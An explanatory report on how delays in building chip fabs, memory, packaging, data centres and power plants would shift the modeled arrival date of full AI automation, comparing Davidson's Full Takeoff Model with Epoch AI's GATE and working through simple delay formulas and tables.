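# How much hardware supply lags delay modeled dates of full automation

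## What does it mean for hardware supply to delay full automation?

Full automation is the point at which artificial intelligence could do all the work that people are paid to do. Some forecasters estimate its date from when the world will have enough computing power to build such a system. The year in which a model reaches full automation is the arrival date. The computing power comes from specialised chips, and a company that wants many more of them must wait while manufacturers build factories, increase output and install the chips in data centres. This wait is the hardware supply lag. A longer lag ought to push the arrival date back, but how far depends on how the modeler represents the lag and what the result is compared with.

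The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988, when he compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method from Moravec to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system, rather than just run one. She treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra computation, and her median date was 2050. Both main models below take their central estimates from her work.

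### Effective compute and the training requirement

Developers create an AI system by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of arithmetic. The unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with fewer steps, so forecasters multiply the steps performed by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute. If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP of 2020. For the largest training run at any moment, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) sets out the identity on which everything else rests:

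effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. The arrival date is, to a first approximation, the year in which their product reaches the training requirement, the effective compute that the modeler thinks is enough to train AI capable of full automation. Forecasters measure the remaining compute gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In one set of default inputs, the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the requirement is 10^36.5, so the gap is 10.8 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 22 years at a steady half an order of magnitude a year, or about 11 years at a full order a year.

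Hardware supply affects two of the three terms. It limits how many chips are available to buy at the going price, and it slows gains in computations per dollar when a better chip needs a new production line. Algorithms can keep improving in the meantime, at least as long as researchers have enough chips for their experiments.

All of this depends on Davidson's assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train a fully capable system even with 2020 algorithms, and that later discoveries only lower that amount. He leaves out training data, which might run short. The requirement is also very uncertain. The range around the 10^36.5 figure runs from 10^33 to 10^41, which is sixteen years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year. No plausible factory delay moves the arrival date as much as a change of that size in the requirement. An estimate of the effect of lags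 is therefore always an estimate of how much later the model reaches a given requirement.

### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, but the same simulation also gives the date of full automation. Full automation here covers only cognitive tasks, which *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of the study, defines as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak and choosing each next action, but not the physical work. Davidson weights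 each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts a task as automatable if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year if they made that a priority. The date therefore marks when AI could take over the work, and actual adoption may come later. Over 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median date was 2043 and the median transition took about three years. A separate *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years.

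Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) lets users simulate how automation affects the whole economy. Epoch AI published the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), with an interactive version in March 2025. An imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise the value of people's lifetime consumption. Full automation covers all labour tasks, including physical ones. This target is broader than Davidson's but no harder to reach in the model, because Epoch AI assumes that software alone can replace a person at any task and leaves out robots. The default training requirement is the 10^36.5 FLOP mentioned above. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future. This caution is justified because the default planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion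 a year, into AI. Epoch AI called this unrealistic in its announcement of *GATE* (2025).

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that GATE's median inputs give an arrival date of 2034, nine years before Davidson's 2043. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the group finds that his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, so the gap should not be read as a disagreement about chips. The more important difference for studying lags is how each model sets spending. Davidson sets the growth of spending by hand. It speeds up at "wake-up", when investors grasp what AI is worth, which he places at the point where AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. GATE's planner foresees the payoff from the beginning and chooses how much to spend based on what chips cost, so its spending also changes if a user makes chips harder to add.

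### Four ways to represent a supply limit

A modeler can put slow factories into a simulation in four ways, and the choice affects the answer.

The simplest kind of lag is a fixed delay, where chips arrive a set number of years after a buyer orders them. Computing power then follows the same growth path, but later. Buyers who foresee the demand can offset much of the delay by ordering early, so it does the most harm when demand surprises them. Davidson includes a fixed delay between hardware research and the production of the newest chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory before they can make a new design.

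By contrast, a limit on the growth rate causes a delay that builds up over time. Davidson guesses that after wake-up, global spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, so a tenfold increase takes about ten years. He based this on recent growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a factory, and the expansion of munitions output in wartime. The growth rate therefore already accounts for construction time, and adding a separate construction delay risks counting it twice.

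A ceiling limits the level of a quantity, not its growth rate, so it doesn't delay anything until the model reaches it. Davidson caps the share of the world's AI chips that a single training run can use. He estimates that effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while that share can still rise, and by about 0.4 once it can't, before any help from AI itself. He also caps spending on the largest run at about 1% of world output, but his simulations typically reach a fully capable system before spending gets that high. GATE's ceiling comes from the heat that computation gives off and has little to do with factories. Epoch AI estimates that the planet could support at most 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, some ten orders of magnitude above the 10^28 that the model starts with for running AI systems.

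The last form is a rising price for speed, which economists call an adjustment cost. In GATE the planner can add chips as fast as it likes, but the faster it expands, the more each chip costs. Let x be the computing capacity added in a year as a share of the capacity already installed. Dividing GATE's cost equation by the ordinary price gives the multiple that the planner pays:

price multiple = [(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

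Here a is a timescale, two years by default, which Epoch AI based on the usual time to build a chip factory. The exponent χ, four by default, sets how steeply the penalty rises. With those values, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the ordinary price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock costs ten times. The weakness of this form is that the planner can always expand faster by spending more, even though no amount of money can build a factory in a month. Epoch AI concedes in the technical paper that limits on advanced chip manufacturing could hold back growth in ways these costs do not fully capture.

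### A delay needs a baseline

A two-year delay has meaning only relative to a baseline. A forecast that extends the recent growth of computing power already includes the ordinary lags, because chip makers had to build factories to produce that growth. Relative to that forecast, hardware supply causes a delay only if the lags get longer. If the baseline is instead a hypothetical world where chips are available on demand, the entire lag counts, so the delay looks larger even though factories take just as long to build.

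Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an example of the first kind of comparison. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and the stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to lengthen lead times by roughly a year, since larger projects need new data centres, then power plants, then factories. With that adjustment, the date slips to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little under two tenfold increases, so the lead time lengthens by less than two years. The date slips by about five years because the waits accumulate, as investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI allows that lead times may lengthen by only about half as much, which would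 shrink the delay.

Compute growth can also slow for reasons other than hardware supply. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It compares a forecast that extends the past growth of OpenAI's computing power with one based on the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These modeled delays come from a spending plan, and the milestone falls well short of full automation. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

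A model's default settings are also a baseline, and they may already include constraints. Davidson's default limits chip spending to a doubling every three years, so a rerun with slower growth measures only the extra delay from tightening that limit. GATE's default already includes steep adjustment costs.

### Two dates that a lag can move

Full automation requires enough hardware to run many copies of a capable AI. Davidson gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough chips to run one copy, which could not replace the people who now do those tasks. He therefore separates the date when AI can perform the work from the date when enough copies can run to do all of it. The first date depends on the largest training run, and the second on runtime compute, the computation available for running trained systems.

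In his model the two dates nearly coincide because the training requirement is so large. His best guesses are 10^36 FLOP to train the system and 10^16 FLOP per second to run one copy, both with 2020 algorithms. A training run of that size spread over about four months needs 10^29 FLOP per second, and the same chips could then run ten trillion copies. GATE's default numbers give a similar result. Each of its "digital workers" does as much of a task as one person would, and needs about 10^24 effective FLOP a year on the hardest tasks. A world that could use 10^36.5 effective FLOP for training within a year could afterwards run about three trillion digital workers on those tasks, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion.

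The dates differ when the training requirement is low. At 10^33, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation gives one billion digital workers, too few to replace everyone if all the work were of the hardest kind. The dates also differ when developers make up for a smaller training run by letting the system compute for longer on each task, which brings the first capable system sooner but lengthens the wait for enough copies. Under GATE's defaults, a run of only 10^34 can be enough for the hardest tasks, but each digital worker on them then needs 100,000 times as much computation. A year's worth of compute on the scale of that run would support only about 100,000 of these workers.

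A supply lag can delay running billions of copies of an AI system more than it delays training the system. A developer whose total stock of chips grows slowly can still enlarge its training runs by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that the leading laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year in this way for another one or two years. Reallocating chips doesn't help with running billions of copies, because that requires a larger total stock.

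## How long does it take to add AI chip capacity?

Adding to the world's stock of AI chips can take four months or five years, depending on whether existing factories can make them. If a factory has the right machines and switches some of its output to AI chips, the wait is the time needed to make and package them. If no factory has capacity available, a manufacturer must first build a new one, equip it and bring it up to full output.

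A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which it cuts into the "logic" chips that do the arithmetic. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chips at high speed. A packaging plant joins the two, and the finished processors go into a data centre with its own supply of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

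### Building and equipping a fab

The most widely used figures come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), which compares when construction and production began at about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average gap was 682 days, or just under 1.9 years. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. *GATE* cites this range as 1.6 to 2.2 years to justify its steep adjustment costs. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Size seems to have mattered less than location. Among fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, averages ranged from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan, though Taiwan's figure rests on only four fabs.

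VerWey's measure understates the full wait because it covers only the time from the start of construction to the start of production. It omits design, permits and other preparation, as well as the time a fab then takes to reach full output, which can be long. The sample excludes expansions of existing fabs, a common way for TSMC and Samsung to add capacity. VerWey gives two to four years as the typical time to build a fab in any country.

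Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, measures the time from permitting and design to the first wafers. By that measure, TechSpot reported, a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. American projects lose time because permits are slow and crews do not build around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

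In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a longer estimate, saying that a contract chip maker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. Wei was commenting on Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's schedule in Arizona fits his estimate of one to two years between construction and mass production. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction of the second fab there was complete. In October the company was still installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). That leaves at least fourteen months between the end of construction and volume production.

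Getting the machines takes much of that time. The scarcest are lithography systems, which project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. VerWey notes that shipping one of its extreme ultraviolet systems takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Epoch AI puts the delivery time for ASML's equipment at 12 to 18 months. A chip maker can't install the machines until the building is ready, but it can order them during construction, so the wait need not lengthen the project.

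Production ramps up after the equipment is installed. A new line makes many faulty chips at first, and its yield, the share of chips that work, rises as engineers find the causes. This makes it hard to say when the lag ends, because a fab that has started production may still be far from full capacity. TSMC began high-volume production of its newest generation of chips, called 2-nanometre, in the fourth quarter of 2025, but TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that the first device containing one would not arrive until the third quarter of 2026.

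Epoch AI estimates that logic chips are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished processors ship, and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. Even with a mature fab, the shortest possible delay between deciding to make more AI chips and delivering them is therefore about four months.

### Packaging, memory, data centres and power

Packaging capacity has grown faster than any other part of the supply chain. TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, called CoWoS, places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about fivefold in those two years, and the last doubling took roughly a year. Packaging was the main limit on AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, and the expansion eased it, according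 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). But TSMC's management said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was still short, according to StatementDog's transcript of its earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Memory became the main limit in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, which would mean a wait of two years or more. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines for them. Demand per chip is also rising. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200. Manufacturers cannot easily make up the shortfall by shifting capacity from ordinary computer memory, because HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity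 per bit, according to an analysis by SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder.

Data centres usually take one to two years to build, and the largest take one to three, according to Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times. But xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, in 122 days, and Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four to five years. Builders can shorten the wait by opening a large site one building at a time.

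Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI uses the low end, two to three years, because it expects demand from AI companies to remove some of the usual obstacles. Power had not become the main limit by early 2026. TSMC's management said in January that the big cloud companies had begun planning their electricity supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has little reason to exaggerate its own failure to keep up, but it learns about power only from its customers.

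These steps overlap considerably. A developer can build the data centre and the power plant while a chip maker builds the fab, and can apply for permits before securing funding. Some steps must happen in order, though. Machines go into a finished building, the ramp needs installed machines, and packaging needs finished logic and memory. An expansion that needs a new fab therefore takes about as long as the fab does. If the fab takes three to five years, as Wei estimates, and making the chips takes another four months, a power plant started a year after the fab would still be ready in time. When existing fabs can supply the chips, the data centre or the power plant is likely to take longest.

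### Lead times by size of investment

How long a buyer waits depends on how much it orders, because larger orders are limited by parts of the supply chain that take longer to expand. Epoch AI set this out in a 2025 table of what limits an AI company at each level of spending on computing power.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
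| Buying processors | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the upper end of the first row to the last row, spending rises 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by about four and a half years. Epoch AI bases its rule that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year on this, although the same article also gives the increase as eight months when it discusses how far the estimate might be off. Lead times don't rise evenly with spending. Going from $1 billion to $3 billion adds about a year, while upgrading a fab takes no longer than building a very large data centre that may cost less.

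Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab relies on American construction times. It starts from the three years TSMC expected construction to take in Arizona and the 2.5-year average for American fabs in the 2010s, then adds time for permits. TSMC is doing most of its building in Taiwan, where fabs have gone up much faster. But Wei's range of three to five years, which was not specific to the United States, overlaps with Epoch AI's.

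The table also covers only one company's spending, whereas a fab serves many customers. Epoch AI expected new fabs to become necessary when a single lab wanted tens or hundreds of millions of processors. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. No lab has spent $300 billion on computing power, yet TSMC is already building new fabs because its customers' combined orders exceed what it can make. Other companies' purchases can therefore lengthen one company's lead time.

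Based on its table, Epoch AI forecast slower growth for individual companies, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Its baseline assumed that OpenAI's computing power grew 2.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's capacity, measured by electrical power, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. More efficient chips raised the growth in computing power to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was still growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold.

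Total chip supply is a better test of how much lead times slow growth worldwide than the growth of these two companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that both grew faster than the industry as a whole, at least in 2025, and a company can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Some of the capacity that opened in 2025 and 2026 also came from projects that began when orders were smaller and waits shorter.

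### Adding capacity without a new fab

Before new fabs open, chip makers can supply more AI computing power by upgrading existing fabs and by giving AI customers wafers that would have gone into phones and personal computers. Chip owners can also add to the supply by keeping old chips running longer.

Moving wafers from phones and personal computers to AI is the quickest of these options. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The other wafers went mostly into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. An AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid those customers, and the finished chips could ship roughly four months later if there was enough memory and packaging.

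This reserve was large, but it can be used only once. Going from 12% of the wafers to all of them would multiply the supply for AI by about eight. New AI capacity has recently grown about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the reserve would last a little over two years, or somewhat longer because each new generation of chips does more with a wafer. SemiAnalysis projected in March 2026 that AI chips will use about 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, as The Decoder reported. Using the remaining 14% for AI would raise AI's supply of those wafers by only about a sixth. The 12% and 86% shares are not quite comparable, because the 12% also covers the older 4- and 5-nanometre processes, which will have more room left.

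Smartphones fell from 46% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 36% to 58%, according to SemiAnalysis. For the first quarter of 2026, TSMC reported 26% for smartphones and 61% for high-performance computing. The company says it doesn't favour any customer when capacity is tight.

Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a fab with new machines takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for delivery. Converting machines a company already owns avoids the delivery wait. TSMC is doing this in Tainan, where it is adapting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. It is also closing two older fabs that work with smaller wafers and using the space to support leading-edge production. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but TSMC's C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that AI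 demand had led the company to depart from this practice.

Running chips longer helps less. *GATE* assumes that 30% of installed computing capacity is lost each year to failure and obsolescence. Suppose the stock triples in a year despite that loss. For every 100 units at the start, 70 survive and manufacturers add 230. If owners kept chips in service long enough to halve the loss, 85 units would survive and the total would be 315 instead of 300. That extra 5% equals about two weeks of growth at that rate. The gain would be larger if supply grew slowly, since old chips would then make up more of the total. Companies already keep their chips for some time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI's long rental contracts keep chips in its fleet for several years.

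### Growth in 2026 and the limits through 2028

Despite all these waits, the world's installed AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about half an order of magnitude a year. Forecasters measure this capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the total had passed 15 million and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power.

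More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. Total installed capacity grew faster than sales while the stock from earlier years was small, but the two growth rates converge if sales grow at a steady rate. Epoch AI estimated in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times over the past year, which is consistent with this. Installed capacity is therefore now growing by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, show up in the data.

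The largest sites have kept up with this growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025. Data centre construction doesn't appear to have held back the leading companies so far, although sites of several gigawatts may take longer to build.

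Chip production is the tighter limit through 2028. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported that TSMC made 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand, and that industry insiders expected it to raise prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. Wei told investors in April that supply was "very tight" even though the company was bringing forward as much equipment as it could. SemiAnalysis judged in March that TSMC would not be able to build enough capacity for at least two more years.

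The new 3-nanometre fabs that could relieve the shortage will start volume production one at a time. TSMC plans to start at a new fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Japan in 2028. In October 2026 it added another Tainan fab, due in the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 20 months from announcement to volume production, but TSMC may have begun planning the fab long before. When it announced the fab, it had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, as 张 reported, and planned 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years.

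Some capacity may come from outside TSMC's own fabs. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use part of the fab that Musk plans to build. Samsung and Intel would still have to win orders from designers who now build their chips around TSMC's processes.

TSMC's growth gives a rough idea of how much the AI industry has relied on wafers from other customers. The company expected its revenue to rise about 44% in 2026, while new AI computing capacity has been growing about 150% a year, or 2.5-fold. If revenue tracked wafer output, total production would account for a factor of 1.44, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 would come from AI's rising share of the wafers and from chips that do more with each one. This split is approximate, since higher prices inflate revenue and the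 most advanced lines may be growing faster than the company as a whole. The contribution from AI's rising share shrinks as that share approaches its maximum. Unless chips improve fast enough to compensate, growth in AI capacity will then depend much more on how quickly companies can build new fabs.

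## When does a supply lag cost months, and when does it cost years?

A late chip factory delays only part of the growth in effective compute, because algorithms keep improving while the factory is unfinished. In his 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another by dividing the gap between them, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, by the rate at which developers close it. The formulas below use the same method to roughly estimate the delay from a supply lag. They are a simplified illustration, not results from the Full Takeoff Model or GATE, which simulate many more effects.

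Let G be the compute gap in orders of magnitude. Let s be the number of orders of magnitude that better algorithms add each year, and h the number that hardware adds through more chips, better chips and larger budgets. Since growth rates add,

arrival time = G ÷ (s + h)

If s and h are both 0.5, developers close one order of magnitude of the gap each year, so a gap of 3 orders of magnitude takes three years to close and a gap of 8 takes eight.

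### Plausible values for the two growth rates

Recent estimates of hardware growth are close to half an order of magnitude a year. The world's installed AI computing capacity is growing by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 0.7 for the computation used to train leading language models. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That comparison implies that the computing power of the largest training systems rises by about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year.

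Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Davidson assumed in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and called this conservative. The studies that *GATE* cites imply 0.23 to 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 0.54, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.6. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. Setting both rates to 0.5 is therefore a convenient middle case, and s may well be higher than h.

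### A one-off delay

Suppose hardware stops growing for L years and then resumes its old pace. Algorithms continue to improve during the pause, and their gains apply at once to chips already in data centres. At the end of the pause, effective compute is h × L orders of magnitude below where it would have been. Developers then make up that shortfall at the full speed of s + h a year, so

delay = L × h ÷ (s + h)

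The formula does not include the size of the gap, so a pause delays full automation by the same amount whether automation is three years away or thirty, provided that the pause ends before the arrival date. With both rates at 0.5, a one-year pause delays it by six months, and a five-year pause, about the longest estimate for building a new fab, delays it by two and a half years.

The fraction h ÷ (s + h) is hardware's share of total progress. If hardware adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (h) and algorithms add 0.78 (s), a one-year pause in hardware growth delays full automation by about four months. With Davidson's slow rate for algorithms, 0.12, the delay is about nine months.

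A complete pause is also an extreme assumption. When a new fab opens late, existing fabs keep producing, so computing power still grows, but more slowly. If hardware growth falls to half its usual rate for a year and then recovers, the delay to full automation is half as long as after a year-long pause, or three months in the case with equal rates. At those rates, a temporary problem would delay full automation by more than a year only if hardware growth stopped for more than two years or ran at half speed for more than four.

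### Permanently slower growth

Now suppose that hardware growth falls from h to a lower rate h′ and stays there. The arrival time becomes G ÷ (s + h′), and the delay is

delay = G × (h − h′) ÷ [(s + h) × (s + h′)]

The size of the gap matters here because the shortfall grows every year until full automation. Halving h from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the combined speed from 1 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of 3 orders of magnitude then takes 4 years to close instead of 3, and a gap of 8 takes 10.7 years instead of 8. Each order of magnitude in the gap adds four months to the delay.

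A supply lag can cause this kind of slowdown if it gets longer as the industry grows. In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. At h = 0.5, hardware normally takes two years to grow tenfold. The extra year makes that three, so h falls to 0.33. A gap of 3 would then take 3.6 years and a gap of 8 would take 9.6. If each tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, the delay on a gap of 8 is about seven months instead of 19.

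Epoch AI's own forecast, in which OpenAI's computing power reaches $1 trillion in 2035 instead of 2030, implies a sharper slowdown, with average growth falling from 0.34 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.18. Halving h therefore roughly matches a serious forecast, although OpenAI has so far grown faster than Epoch AI assumed.

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's spending projections are also longer for more distant milestones. AI that completes week-long software tasks half of the time arrives two years late, compared with four years for month-long tasks. Developers reach most of the easier milestones before compute growth slows, so the slowdown delays the harder ones more. Whitfill and colleagues also tested what happens if extra compute yields diminishing returns, as their data weakly suggest. The delay for week-long tasks then rises from two years to seven,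 because developers need more compute to reach the same ability and must acquire it at the slower rate.

The start date of a slowdown matters for the same reason. If hardware growth halves only after three years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes just as the slowdown begins, so there is no delay. A gap of eight still has five orders of magnitude left, and the delay is 20 months instead of 32.

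### A ceiling on hardware

A ceiling lets hardware grow at its usual rate until it has added K orders of magnitude in total, and then stops it. Algorithms must close whatever gap remains. Hardware reaches the ceiling after K ÷ h years, and by then algorithms have also been improving for that long. There is no delay if

G ≤ K × (s + h) ÷ h

A limit on how much hardware can add delays full automation only if the gap is too large to close before hardware reaches that limit. The arrival time is then (G − K) ÷ s, where G is the gap and K is the most hardware can add, both in orders of magnitude, and s is the number of orders of magnitude algorithms add each year. If K is 2 and hardware and algorithms each add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, hardware reaches its limit after four years, when developers have closed four orders of magnitude of the gap. A gap of three is unaffected, but a gap of eight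 takes 12 years instead of eight, because algorithms must supply the other six orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year.

This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, since they are the only source of progress after hardware stops growing. For a gap of 8 orders of magnitude, the hardware ceiling delays full automation by about a year and a half if algorithms add 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and by more than 13 years if they add 0.25.

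Davidson's cap on the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use works in a similar way. He supposed that a rising share could cover one order of magnitude of the distance between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Crossing a distance of four orders of magnitude then takes about eight years, while crossing two takes two to three years. Halving the distance cuts the time by about two-thirds because the rising share covers a quarter of the longer distance and half of the shorter one.

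The leading companies still have some of this room. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. From 20%, they could grow at most fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, by taking chips from others. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share would reach about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to fall from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to the world's rate of about 0.48.

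That is a modest slowdown, and few real limits would stop hardware growth entirely. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, companies could add to their stock for years, and chips would keep improving. According to the dashboard, performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023. If hardware in the example above kept growing at that rate after reaching the ceiling, a gap of 8 would take about ten years instead of 12. A ceiling on spending therefore causes about half as much delay as a ceiling on computing power.

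### The same gap under different limits

The table compares these cases with both growth rates at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

| Limit on hardware | Arrival with a gap of 3 | Delay | Arrival with a gap of 8 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | None | 8 years | None |
| Growth stops for one year | 3.5 years | 6 months | 8.5 years | 6 months |
| Growth stops for five years | 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 10.5 years | 2.5 years |
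| Growth halves permanently | 4 years | 1 year | 10.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Growth stops permanently after two orders of magnitude | 3 years | None | 12 years | 4 years |

A supply lag can delay the modeled date of full automation by months or years, depending on the form of the limit and the size of the gap. A single late generation of factories delays it by months. A permanent slowdown delays it by more than a year only if the gap is larger than 3, and the ceiling only if the gap is larger than 5. With the gap of 10.8 that GATE's default inputs imply for the start of 2025, the slowdown would delay it by 3.6 years and the ceiling by 6.8. Developers have closed part of that gap since then.

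The gap also affects which limit causes the longest delay. The five-year pause does at a gap of 3, where the ceiling causes little or no delay, but the ceiling does at a gap of 8. Two forecasters who agree about chip factories can therefore disagree about the delay if they assume different training requirements.

Under a ceiling, uncertainty about the gap increases the expected delay. If gaps of 3 and 8 are equally likely, the delay is zero in one case and four years in the other, so the expected delay is two years. Using only the average gap of 5.5 would give a delay of a year and a half. Under a permanent slowdown, uncertainty doesn't increase the expected delay, because the delay rises in proportion to the gap.

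### Why a lag needs a rise in demand

Ordinary construction times delay full automation only when buyers want more growth in hardware supply than manufacturers planned for several years earlier.

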